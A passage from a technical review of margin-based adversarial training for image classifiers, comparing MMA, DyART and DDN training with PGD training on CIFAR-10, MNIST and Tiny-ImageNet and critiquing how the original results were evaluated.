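When $\epsilon$ is smaller than the margin, training raises a lower bound on the margin. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the margin is 1.2, and the loss at distance 0.5 is −0.7. Lowering that loss increases the distance at which $\ell$ reaches −0.7, and this distance is always less than the margin. This is a stronger guarantee, but it still allows the margin to shrink. If the update changes $\ell$ from $\delta - 1.2$ to $4(\delta - 0.7)$, the loss at 0.5 falls to −0.8 and the lower bound rises from 0.5 to 0.525, but the margin drops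 from 1.2 to 0.7. The theorem does rule out the margin falling to 0.5 or below.

This suggests starting with a small radius and increasing it, so that $\epsilon$ is below the margin for more images early in training. Ding and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in L-infinity by raising the radius linearly from zero over the first 50 epochs. Training at a fixed radius of 24/255 had produced a model with only 10.9% accuracy on clean images, which is close to guessing. When they increased the radius gradually to 24/255, the model reached 58.4% on clean images and 41.1% under attack at 8/255. The schedule made little difference at final radii of 8/255 and 16/255, where ordinary PGD training already worked. These results fit the theory, though starting with easier examples might help for other reasons.

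On MNIST, the gradual schedule was enough on its own. Training with it at an L-infinity radius of 0.45 gave 87.3% robust accuracy at radius 0.4, compared with about 85% for MMA, which chooses a radius for each image.

### The MMA training algorithm

MMA estimates each margin with PGD followed by a line search. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Separate the images that the model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
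2. Run PGD on each correctly classified image, with the radius set to the margin found for that image in the previous epoch.
3. Search along the direction of the PGD perturbation for the point where the loss is zero, using ten bisection steps. Search inwards if PGD caused an error, and outwards up to $1.05\,d_{\max}$ if it didn't.
4. Save the new length for the next epoch, and leave the adversarial example out of the update if this length is $d_{\max}$ or more.
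5. Update the weights using the remaining adversarial examples and the clean images.

The line search corrects the length of the perturbation but not its direction, as in the version of DeepFool with a line search. The radius saved from the last epoch helps with the direction. If the margin has hardly changed since then, PGD searches a ball that just reaches the boundary, so the point of highest loss is close to the nearest error. On CIFAR-10, ten PGD steps are enough for training, and the bisection adds only forward passes. Ding and colleagues note that another minimum-norm attack, such as DDN, could replace the PGD run and the line search in steps 2 and 3.

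**The surrogate loss.** The gradient of the lead changes abruptly when a different class becomes the strongest rival, and this made training unstable. MMA replaces the highest rival score with a smooth maximum over all rival scores:

$$\ell_{\text{soft}}(x) = \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{f_j(x)} - f_y(x)$$

This soft version of $\ell$ is zero where the true class has a probability of one half. It is never smaller than $\ell$, so the search reaches the soft boundary no later than the real one, and the soft margin is a lower bound on the true margin. With ten classes, the true class's logit can still exceed the next largest by up to $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ on the soft boundary, so the model classifies some of the training examples correctly.

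The gradient of cross-entropy is the gradient of $\ell_{\text{soft}}$ multiplied by the total probability of the wrong classes, which is one half at the soft boundary. The two gradients therefore always have the same direction, so MMA can train with ordinary cross-entropy.

But MMA also drops the factor $1/\|\nabla_\delta \ell\|$ from the margin gradient. Xu and colleagues criticise this because the result is no longer the gradient of the average margin. If the loss has a slope of 2 at one image's boundary and 20 at another's, the correct formula gives the first image ten times the weight, while MMA weights them equally. Each image's update still points the right way for that image, but the sum of the updates may not point the right way for the average margin.

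When Ding and colleagues trained only on boundary examples and misclassified images, the loss became very flat around each image, which made the boundary hard to find with PGD. They therefore added the loss on clean images, weighting it one third and the original training loss two thirds. On CIFAR-10 with $d_{\max} = 32/255$, this lowered clean accuracy from 86.1% to 84.4% and raised average robust accuracy over eight radii from 21.1% to 22.5%. Their explanation for the surprising drop in clean accuracy is that the added term makes the loss steeper around each image, so the attack works better and training puts more emphasis on robustness.

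### Results against fixed-budget training

Ding and colleagues trained networks of the same size with MMA and with PGD at a range of radii. They counted an image as robust only if it survived ten PGD attacks on the model itself and all the PGD examples made for the other models. The table gives some of the L-infinity results on CIFAR-10, with accuracy in percent and radii in units of 1/255. The average covers clean accuracy and robust accuracy at eight radii from 4 to 32.

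| Training | Clean | 8 | 12 | 16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\epsilon = 8$ | 85.1 | 46.5 | 26.6 | 12.3 | 27.3 |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 16$ | 68.9 | 46.1 | 33.6 | 22.7 | 28.3 |
| MMA, $d_{\max} = 12$ | 88.6 | 43.4 | 24.1 | 11.5 | 26.9 |
| MMA, $d_{\max} = 32$ | 84.4 | 47.2 | 31.5 | 18.9 | 29.4 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 52.9 | 33.0 | 18.2 | 30.5 |

With the larger threshold, MMA matched PGD training at $\epsilon = 8/255$ both on clean images and against attacks of radius 8/255, and did clearly better at larger radii. PGD training at 16/255 was more robust at radius 16/255 but lost over 15 points of clean accuracy. MMA was also less sensitive to its setting than PGD training. Raising $d_{\max}$ from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by about four points, while PGD training at 24/255 failed completely. TRADES, a fixed-budget method that balances clean accuracy against a separate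 robustness term, had the best average of any model tested and was nearly six points ahead of MMA at 8/255.

In L2, MMA's advantage over PGD training was smaller.

| Training | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\epsilon = 1$ | 83.3 | 66.7 | 46.1 | 11.9 | 39.7 |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 2$ | 71.1 | 59.8 | 47.9 | 23.2 | 41.8 |
| MMA, $d_{\max} = 2$ | 84.2 | 65.9 | 45.7 | 14.2 | 40.5 |
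| MMA, $d_{\max} = 3$ | 82.1 | 64.2 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 41.6 |

The average covers clean accuracy and accuracy at five radii from 0.5 to 2.5. A well-chosen fixed radius gives nearly the same results as MMA at small radii. MMA's main benefit is 11 points more clean accuracy than PGD at $\epsilon = 2$, with a similar average.

MMA's stated goal was a higher average margin, but a model trained with a fixed budget had a higher average when Ding and colleagues estimated margins with the Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 test images. The average was 1.09 for MMA with $d_{\max} = 3$ and 1.19 for PGD training at $\epsilon = 2.5$, even though the PGD model misclassified a third of the images before any attack. MMA had a slightly higher median, 0.92 compared with 0.88, so its margins were more evenly distributed.

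They also used 1,000-step DDN to track the margins of 500 training images in the same two types of model. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had a margin below 0.05 in the PGD model and 20.4% in the MMA model. Ding and colleagues conclude that PGD training fails to widen the margins of difficult images, as their theory predicts when $\epsilon$ is too large. But misclassified images have a margin of zero, and the PGD model misclassified 35% of test images, compared with 18% for the MMA model. Much of the difference in margins may therefore reflect ordinary accuracy. A PGD model trained at radius 1, with about the same clean accuracy as MMA, would have been a better comparison.

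### Re-evaluation under stronger attacks

MMA's L-infinity results depend heavily on the attack. The next table shows robust accuracy before and after Ding and colleagues added the examples transferred from other models.

| CIFAR-10 model | 8/255: direct PGD | 8/255: with transfer | 16/255: direct PGD | 16/255: with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | 46.5 | 46.5 | 12.4 | 12.3 |
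| MMA, $d_{\max} = 32/255$ | 50.2 | 47.2 | 30.0 | 18.9 |
| The same, without the clean loss | 53.7 | 46.3 | 32.9 | 16.0 |

Adversarial examples transferred from other models hardly affected the PGD model, but lowered MMA's robust accuracy by 3 points at 8/255 and 11 points at 16/255. Transferred examples should add little when the attacker already knows the model's gradients, so these drops show that direct PGD missed many adversarial examples on the MMA model. It probably missed them because of the same flat loss that made PGD less effective during training.

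Ding and colleagues argue that gradient masking is unlikely, because an attack that doesn't use gradients found no errors that PGD had missed. They ran that attack on only 100 test images, at a radius of 8/255. The transferred examples had revealed errors on 3% of images at that radius, so the test was too small to settle the question.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to avoid such errors. They tested more than 50 published models and in all but one case found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10%. One cause they identify is that most papers relied on PGD or weaker versions of it. AutoAttack includes two non-PGD attacks, FAB and the black-box Square Attack.

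Xu and colleagues later retrained MMA on a wider network and tested it with AutoAttack. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 44.0%, compared with 47.2% in the original results. The network and training details changed along with the attack, so the gap doesn't isolate the attack's effect. A wider network would normally do better.

In the original results, MMA was 0.7 points ahead of PGD training at 8/255. In the newer ones, PGD training reached 53.2%, 9 points ahead of MMA. MMA also lost its advantage at 16/255, where it scored 13.8% and PGD training 16.1%. Stronger attacks probably explain part of this reversal, since the original tests overstated MMA's robustness more than that of PGD training. Better training explains another part. Xu and colleagues used a wider network, averaged the weights over time and stopped training before robustness on validation images declined. Their PGD baseline scored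 nearly 7 points higher than the one in *MMA Training*, despite the stronger attacks.

### When one margin grows and another shrinks

A training step can widen the average margin while making one image less robust, because each image's margin has its own gradient but all images share the same weights. Suppose a network has two weights, and the margins of two images have gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-2, 1)$. A step along their sum, $(-1, 1)$, changes the first margin at a rate of −1 and the second at a rate of 3.

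Xu and colleagues measured how often PGD training moves the decision boundary closer to a training image. They took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one with no robustness and one with 42% robust accuracy, and applied one update to each with $\epsilon = 8/255$. They used a long run of FAB to find each image's nearest boundary point and computed how fast that part of the boundary was moving. Among correctly classified images with a margin below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though these images were in the batch that produced the update.

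A related conflict occurs in ordinary training, which uses no attacks. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, present evidence that ordinary training improves accuracy by increasing the smallest margin but reduces the average margin.

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose is Dynamics-Aware Robust Training, or DyART. It gives more weight to images with small margins. The cost of a margin $R$ is

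$$h(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha} e^{-\alpha R} \quad \text{if } R < r_0, \qquad h(R) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

The slope of this function has magnitude $e^{-\alpha R}$, so smaller margins influence the update more. In the two-weight example, giving the first image 2.25 times the weight of the second changes the step to $(0.25, 1)$. The two margins then grow at rates of 0.25 and 0.5. Weighting can't widen both margins if the two images have exactly opposite gradients, because any step that widens one margin narrows the other.

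### How DyART finds boundary points

The full FAB attack is too slow for training because every iteration needs a gradient for each class. DyART uses a soft boundary like MMA's, which combines all rival classes into one function, so each iteration needs only one gradient. A temperature setting brings the soft boundary closer to the real one. With ten classes and DyART's temperature of 5, the true class can lead its closest rival by at most 0.44 on the soft boundary, compared with 2.2 for MMA.

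DyART runs this version of FAB for 20 iterations, then checks two conditions. The lead must be close to zero, and at least 90% of the pixels that changed by the maximum amount must have changed in the direction that lowers the lead. About 95% of the points pass, and DyART discards the rest. The nearest point in L-infinity must also meet a third condition, that the gradient is zero for every pixel that changed by less than the maximum. Xu and colleagues leave this check out of training because hardly any points pass it after 20 iterations. Even with 100 iterations of the full attack, only about 85% of points passed all three checks, and passing proves only that there is no closer error in the area around the point found.

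DyART starts with ten epochs of ordinary training, because only correctly classified images have a margin. On a ResNet-18, one DyART update took 1,171 milliseconds, compared with 531 for ten-step PGD training and 46 for ordinary training. Cutting the search to ten iterations reduced DyART's time to 743 milliseconds.

### Does the weighting explain the results?

The table gives results under AutoAttack for CIFAR-10 in L-infinity, with radii in units of 1/255.

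| Training | Clean | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\epsilon = 8$ | 85.7 | 71.2 | 53.2 | 16.1 |
| TRADES | 82.9 | 70.7 | 54.3 | 21.6 |
| MMA | 83.2 | 64.4 | 44.0 | 13.8 |
| DyART, $\alpha = 3$ | 85.6 | 71.7 | 54.7 | 20.8 |
| DyART, equal weights ($\alpha = 0$) | 85.1 | 71.7 | 54.8 | 21.6 |

DyART has 1.5 points more robust accuracy than PGD training at 8/255, with the same clean accuracy. It is only 0.4 points ahead of TRADES at that radius, but has 2.6 points more clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with low-resolution images, DyART had the highest robust accuracy at all five radii, though its lead over the next best method at 8/255 was only 0.2 points (18.0% and 17.8%). Adding ten million generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set raised DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 to 63.9%.

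The equal-weights row casts doubt on the proposed explanation, because DyART did just as well at 8/255 when every image below the threshold had the same weight. The weighting probably matters little because L-infinity margins are so small. The threshold $r_0$ is 16/255, or about 0.063, so with $\alpha = 3$ DyART's formula gives an image at the boundary only $e^{0.188} \approx 1.2$ times the weight of one at the threshold. With $\alpha = 8$ the ratio is still only about 1.65, and robust accuracy at 8/255 falls slightly, to 53.9%.

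So most of DyART's lead of more than 10 points over MMA must come from something else. DyART keeps the slope factor that MMA drops, uses a tighter soft boundary, discards boundary points that fail its checks, and has a lower threshold (16/255 instead of 32/255). Xu and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so it isn't clear which matters most.

DyART reduced the conflict between images. In the network with no robustness, the boundary moved closer to 15.3% of the images with a margin below 4/255 under DyART, compared with 29.2% under PGD training. In longer runs, the share fell over time for both methods and was consistently lower for DyART, but it never reached zero. Xu and colleagues do not report this measurement for equal weights, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from the cost function or the more accurate boundary points.

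### When a larger margin costs accuracy

A larger margin isn't always better. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who introduced helper-based adversarial training in 2022, found that adversarial training increases margins along adversarial directions by more than robustness requires. According to Xu and colleagues' summary of the finding, this excess may be one reason robust models are less accurate on clean images. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that as the training radius grows, more images have an excessive margin, and adversarial examples made from images near the boundary then fall well inside the region of another class's natural images. It proposes pushing the boundary only slightly during training.

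Widening margins too far can lower test accuracy without changing training accuracy. Suppose the nearest test image of another class is 0.6 away from a training image. If training pushes the margin of the training image to 0.7, the model has to misclassify the test image. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to such overestimated margins. IMA raises the allowed margin gradually and relies on the user to watch for a decline in validation accuracy.

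The thresholds in MMA and DyART limit the excess, but they apply the same limit to every image. Raising DyART's threshold from 16/255 to 20/255, with equal weights, lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.1% to 82.2%. Robust accuracy stayed at 54.8% at the standard test radius of 8/255 and rose from 21.6% to 24.8% at 16/255.

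## Adversarial training with DDN

The simplest way to train on nearest errors is to run a minimum-norm attack on every image and train on the results. Rony and colleagues did this with DDN. Their method keeps the usual training loop and replaces only the attack, so it doesn't need the smoothed boundary or the separate clean loss that MMA uses.

### The recipe

Training repeats three steps for each batch:

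1. Run DDN for 100 steps on every image, using the current weights.
2. If the perturbation is longer than the training cap $\epsilon$, shorten it to that length by replacing $\delta$ with $\epsilon\,\delta / \|\delta\|_2$.
3. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the perturbed images, keeping their original labels.

The loss is $J(x+\delta, y, \theta)$, computed only on the adversarial image. Some earlier forms of adversarial training averaged the losses on the clean and adversarial images, but here the clean image is only the starting point of the attack.

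Rony and colleagues set the cap to 2.4 on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. They trained the MNIST network for 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, then for 20 more at 0.001. They trained the CIFAR-10 network on clean images first, then on DDN examples for 30 epochs at the final learning rate of the clean training, 0.0008.

Rony and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the theoretical guarantees of Madry and colleagues' min-max objective. They argue that PGD only approximates the maximum in that objective, so the choice between the two methods has to rest on experiments.

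### What the cap does to the training examples

The five images from earlier have margins from 0.1 to 1.2. With a cap of 1.0, if DDN finds the nearest errors, the training examples for the first four images lie just past the boundary. The fifth image has a margin of 1.2, so the cap pulls its example back to a distance of 1.0, where the model still classifies it correctly.

An example on the cap need not be the one with the highest loss there, because DDN looks for the nearest boundary and not for the worst point at distance 1.0. Suppose the fifth image can reach the boundary in two directions, and only two classes matter:

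| Direction | Distance to boundary | Lead at distance 1.0 | Cross-entropy at distance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

DDN follows direction A because the boundary is nearer there, and the shortened example has a loss of 0.13. PGD would follow direction B, where the loss is more than three times as high. The example from direction B also affects the weights about three times as much per unit of lead, because the slope of the cross-entropy is the probability of the wrong class (0.38 for B and 0.12 for A). For images with large margins, DDN can therefore give a weaker training signal than PGD at the same radius.

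When the model misclassifies an image before any attack, DDN treats the original as already adversarial and shrinks its radius at every step, to about 0.006 after 100 steps if the image stays misclassified. The training example is then almost identical to the clean image, so the model gets ordinary training on it. PGD would instead push the image further into the wrong class. This difference may help DDN training preserve clean accuracy.

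The test results roughly indicate how common each case was by the end of training. On CIFAR-10, the trained model misclassified 11% of clean test images, and the measured margin was below the cap for 49% and above it for 40%. On MNIST, the median margin was 2.55, so more than half of the test images had margins above the cap of 2.4. Training images probably had larger margins than test images. A large share of the adversarial examples therefore lay at a fixed distance from their originals by the end of training, as PGD examples usually do.

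### The 2018 results

Rony and colleagues compared their models with the adversarially trained models that Madry and colleagues had released. They attacked each model with the full Carlini-Wagner search, DeepFool and 1,000-step DDN, and kept the smallest perturbation for each image. The smaller and larger L2 radii in the table are 1.5 and 2.0 on MNIST, and 0.5 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. Accuracies are in percent.

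| Dataset | Training | Clean | Smaller radius | Larger radius | Median L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Undefended | 99.4 | 40.8 | 9.2 | 1.39 |
| | Madry model | 98.5 | 67.3 | 38.6 | 1.83 |
| | DDN | 99.0 | 87.2 | 74.8 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | – | 0.1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| | Madry model | 87.3 | 56.1 | 24.4 | 0.58 |
| | DDN | 89.0 | 67.6 | 39.9 | 0.82 |

The DDN models had higher clean accuracy on both datasets and higher robust accuracy at every radius tested. On CIFAR-10, their robust accuracy was 11.5 points higher at radius 0.5 and 15.5 points higher at radius 1.0.

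Models trained on DDN examples showed no sign of resisting DDN in particular. At radius 0.5, the CIFAR-10 model scored 68.0% under DDN and 67.9% under Carlini-Wagner, which uses a different loss and a different search. On MNIST, the scores under the two attacks were also within half a point of each other.

The attacks' results differed more on the Madry MNIST model, where accuracy at radius 1.5 was 69.9% under DDN, 73.0% under Carlini-Wagner and 67.3% under all three attacks combined, so each attack missed errors that another found. FMN later improved on DDN's perturbations far more on an MNIST model trained with L-infinity attacks than on the DDN-trained one, so the 2018 table probably understates the gap on MNIST.

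Some perturbations against the DDN-trained MNIST model changed the digit itself. In one published example, a 0 became a 6. *Supplementary material for Decoupling Direction and Norm* also shows attacked CIFAR-10 images that resemble the new class, but these were hand-picked, and randomly chosen examples still needed only faint changes to fool the model. When an attack changes what the image depicts, the model's new answer is not really a mistake, so perfect accuracy at such radii would be the wrong goal.

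### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

A model trained with DDN also took third place among robust models in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. The contest, described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), used Tiny ImageNet images in 200 classes. A model's score was the median, over the test images, of the smallest L2 perturbation that any of the five best attacks could find, so the contest measured the margins that DDN training is meant to widen. The attacks had access only to the model's decisions and could make at most 1,000 queries per image.

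The DDN entry was a single ResNeXt-50 that Rony and Hafemann trained first on ImageNet and then for nine epochs on DDN examples with a cap of 2.0. The sample command in their published code, *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge*, sets the cap to 1. The winning team combined three networks trained with TRADES, and the runner-up combined three trained with PGD. DDN's place is respectable for a single model, but the entries differed in too many ways for the ranking to be good evidence about the attacks used in training.

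The runner-up team trained on PGD examples and on examples transferred from other models. It stopped each transfer attack as soon as the attack fooled a model that had already been adversarially trained, which adapted the attack's strength to each image. The team reported that the transferred examples did not improve performance when the attacks continued past that point. This finding fits the idea behind DDN training, but it concerns transferred examples and the team gave no figures for it.

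After the contest, Brendel and colleagues also attacked the three winning defences with full access to their gradients. The defences still did better than the baseline models, but only slightly.

### The norm changed along with the attack

The 2018 comparison is seriously flawed because the two sets of models were trained for different norms. Rony and colleagues took the rival models from MadryLab's public code pages. The original paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), names two such pages as the source of its trained models. The training attack could change each pixel by at most 0.3 in *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) and by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale in *cifar10 challenge* (2017). Both are L-infinity limits, while the DDN models were trained on L2 perturbations and every test was in L2.

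The two limits allow very different changes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the test radius of 0.5, but no single value may change by more than 0.031. An L2 attack with a radius of 0.5 can change a single value by as much as 0.5, about 16 times the limit used in training, so robustness to small changes across the whole image doesn't guarantee robustness to large changes in a few values.

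On MNIST, training against attacks in one norm can leave a model with no robustness to attacks in another. In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained networks on PGD examples in either L-infinity (radius 0.3) or L2 (radius 4.0) and attacked each in the other norm. The L-infinity model at first seemed robust to L2 attacks, with 92.8% accuracy under PGD. Because a flat loss can mislead PGD, Li and colleagues then averaged the gradient over many noisy copies of the image before each step, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

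Conversely, the model trained on L2 examples scored 0.4% under L-infinity PGD, compared with 92.5% for the L-infinity model. These near-zero results are reliable because the attacks found the errors. The L2 model's 96.6% under the averaged L2 attack is less convincing. A radius of 4.0 is far beyond the DDN-trained model's median margin of 2.55, so the attack may have missed many errors.

Li and colleagues did not test DDN-trained models, and they found no similar collapse on CIFAR-10. The mismatch may therefore matter less on that dataset, but it could still account for a gap of 11.5 points. The 2018 experiment can't separate the effect of using DDN from the effect of training in the test norm.

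### A comparison within L2

A fairer comparison uses models that all trained for L2. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, test published defences with AutoAttack and keep a separate ranking for L2 attacks of radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10. To keep the test meaningful, they accept only models with usable gradients and no randomness, and exclude those that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. Four of the older entries allow a comparison between PGD and methods that train near the boundary:

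| Entry | Training attack | Network | Clean | Robust at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom2019Robustness | PGD | ResNet-50 | 90.83 | 69.24 |
| Rice2020Overfitting | PGD, stopped early | PreActResNet-18 | 88.67 | 67.68 |
| Rony2019Decoupling | DDN | WRN-28-10 | 89.05 | 66.44 |
| Ding2020MMA | PGD with a line search | WRN-28-4 | 88.02 | 66.09 |

An earlier version of the RobustBench website's ranking marks all four models as trained without extra data. AutoAttack lowered the DDN model's robust accuracy by only about one point from the 2018 figure of 67.6%, so the model's robustness was real. But it no longer has an advantage over PGD training, since the two PGD models score 1.2 and 2.8 points higher.

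The same table suggests that most of the original gap came from the norm. The Madry model scored 56.1% in the 2018 tests, while the two L2 PGD models score 67.7% and 69.2% under a stronger set of attacks. Changing the norm while keeping PGD is therefore associated with a gain of 12 to 13 points, as large as the whole advantage Rony and colleagues reported for DDN. The networks and training settings also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm, but it leaves little reason to attribute the gap to the choice of attack.

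MMA is the other near-boundary method. Its attack, which Ding and colleagues call AN-PGD, is the combination of PGD and a line search described earlier. MMA's robust accuracy is 0.35 points below DDN's. With 10,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about half a point, so this gap is weak evidence that DDN is more robust.

### What the ranking leaves open

The ranking doesn't establish that PGD examples are better for training either, because the four entries differ in more than the attack.

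DDN's network is larger than the one in the Rice entry, which should have helped DDN. Rebuffi2021Fixing, another method in the ranking, appears with both types of network and scores 75.9% with the PreActResNet-18 and 78.8% with the WRN-28-10. If size helps about as much without the generated images that Rebuffi2021Fixing used, DDN would trail the Rice entry by about 4 points on equal networks instead of 1.2. MMA's network is much narrower than DDN's, which should have put MMA at a disadvantage against DDN.

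The DDN model was trained on clean images for 200 epochs, then adversarially for only 30, all at a low learning rate. Those 30 epochs may have been too few to change the model enough, or they may have been too many. The code released with the Rice entry, locuslab's *robust overfitting*, comes with a warning that robust test error starts to rise after the first drop in the learning rate, often after just one epoch. The Rice model avoids this by stopping early, its only improvement on standard PGD training. Rony and colleagues don't report robust accuracy during the 30 epochs, so it isn't clear which problem, if either, affected their model.

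*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* compares two widely used recipes that differ in weight decay, the random starting point of PGD and how the network normalises its activations during the attack. These details alone could change robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5 points, nearly twice the largest gap between DDN and PGD in the table.

**The cap.** The DDN model trained with a cap of 1.0, twice the test radius, while the ResNet-50 trained with PGD at exactly 0.5, so a test at 0.5 may favour the ResNet-50. The MMA experiments included a PGD model trained in L2 at a radius of 1.0, which is a closer match:

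| Training | Clean | Robust at 0.5 | Robust at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, cap 1.0 | 89.0 | 67.6 | 39.9 |
| PGD, radius 1.0 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 46.1 |

With the same limit, DDN training gave nearly 6 points more clean accuracy than PGD training and 6 points less robust accuracy at radius 1.0. The networks and test attacks differed, but the way DDN chooses its examples would produce this pattern. An image with a margin of 0.1 contributes an example at a distance near 0.1, so it doesn't train the model against perturbations of size 1.0 until its margin has grown. A DDN limit of 1.0 therefore probably acts like a somewhat smaller PGD radius. Differences between the methods at equal limits may then reflect a different balance between accuracy and robustness rather than a better or worse method.

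### Where the L2 scores stand

Better training methods have since produced much more robust models than these four. The highest L2 score that Croce and colleagues list is 84.97%, for a WRN-70-16 from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network's features after training, is second with 84.33%. As of 2026, it is the newest L2 entry in their list.

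The gap of more than 18 points between DDN and the leader has little to do with network size. The 2023 method scores 83.68% with a WRN-28-10, the same type of network as in the DDN entry. Much of the improvement seems to come from additional training images, either real or generated by a model. Two 2020 entries that used larger networks than DDN's but no extra data reached 74.5% and 73.7%.

The ranking doesn't list the attack used to train each model, so it doesn't show whether any of the leading models trained on minimum-norm examples. The seven highest entries come from four papers, whose titles mention generated images, data augmentation and changes to the trained network, but no new training attack. In L2, these choices have had a much larger measured effect than the choice between DDN and PGD, which makes a difference of only a few points.

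### An experiment that would isolate the attack

A direct test would train the same network on the same data, in the same norm, with the same cap and the same number of gradient passes. DDN and PGD would still differ in two ways, because DDN chooses both a different direction and a different length for the perturbation. Four versions of the training would separate these effects:

| | Stop just past the boundary, or at the cap if that is nearer | Always move to the cap |
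|---|---|---|
| **Direction from DDN** | DDN training | DDN perturbations stretched to the cap |
| **Direction from PGD** | PGD perturbations cut back by a line search | PGD training |

If training on the nearest error helps because of where that error lies on the boundary, the two versions that use DDN's direction should do better. If it helps because difficult images aren't pushed too far, the two versions that stop at the boundary should do better, whichever attack supplies the direction. All four versions would need to treat misclassified images the same way, because DDN otherwise leaves them almost unchanged.

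A comparison at seven or ten attack steps would suit PGD, but DDN would depend on its starting radius. Giving both attacks 100 steps avoids this, although PGD needs fewer. All versions could start from the same clean model and train for 30 epochs, which takes about 3,030 gradient passes per image for each version, plus a few forward passes for the line searches. This test would measure the quality of the examples but not whether DDN is worth its computation, because standard seven-step PGD could train for nearly 380 epochs with the same number of passes.

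Researchers would also need to train each version with several caps, such as 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, to compare robust accuracy between models with equal clean accuracy. They would have to use the same rule on validation images to decide when to stop training each version, and repeat each run with different random seeds because the expected differences are only a few points. The final test should cover a range of radii and use attacks other than the two that generated the training examples.

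## Adversarial training with other minimum-norm and near-boundary attacks

Szegedy and colleagues trained on minimum-norm examples in 2013, before DDN existed. They used MNIST and a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and continually replaced a random part of the pool with new ones. The network's test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with weight decay alone and about 1.3% for one trained with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training.

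These are errors on clean digits, so they don't show whether the network became more robust. Szegedy and colleagues saw an improvement only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the results, keeping a separate pool of adversarial examples for each layer. Examples for the higher layers seemed to help much more than perturbed inputs. A small change to a hidden layer may not correspond to any small change in the pixels, so this method is only loosely related to training on the nearest adversarial image.

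### Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples

In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained two MNIST networks and two CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs on DeepFool examples alone, at half the original learning rate. They did the same with FGSM examples. In both cases, they kept the adversarial examples fixed for all five epochs instead of regenerating them as the network changed.

The DeepFool paper measured robustness as the norm of DeepFool's perturbation divided by the norm of the image, averaged over the test set. Training on DeepFool examples raised this ratio by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on Network in Network (NIN), the more accurate of the two CIFAR-10 models. Training on FGSM examples sometimes lowered it. The table gives the percent test error on clean images after the extra epochs.

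| Network | DeepFool examples | FGSM examples | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.8 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, NIN | 11.2 | 21.2 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 20.0 | 28.6 | 22.6 |

Training on DeepFool examples slightly improved clean accuracy on all four networks, while training on FGSM examples reduced it by 6 to 10 points on CIFAR-10. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the FGSM perturbations were too large. In their earlier comparison of the attacks, they had set FGSM's radius just high enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, which made the FGSM perturbations 3.5 to 5 times as long as DeepFool's. On the MNIST LeNet, the average FGSM perturbation was as long as the image itself.

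To test this explanation, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 1, 2 or 3 before training on them. The network became less robust as the multiplier grew. Each perturbation had the same direction in all three versions, so the length must have caused the difference. Some of the longer perturbations changed the digit, so the network was trained on wrong labels. In one published example, an image labeled 1 gradually becomes a 7.

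This suggests only that training near the boundary works better than training on very large perturbations that are never updated. The experiment did not include PGD training, which also uses examples beyond the boundary but limits the size of their perturbations and generates new ones for every batch.

Another weakness is that DeepFool was used both to generate the training examples and to measure the resulting robustness. DeepFool overestimates margins by an amount that varies with the model, so part of the 40% to 50% gain could come from a change in that overestimate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues demonstrated this kind of problem for FGSM. They fine-tuned NIN on FGSM examples at a tenth of the original learning rate and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM measurements exaggerated the effect of the training and missed a loss of robustness in the first epoch that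 DeepFool detected.

### Why a fixed set of examples is a weak defence

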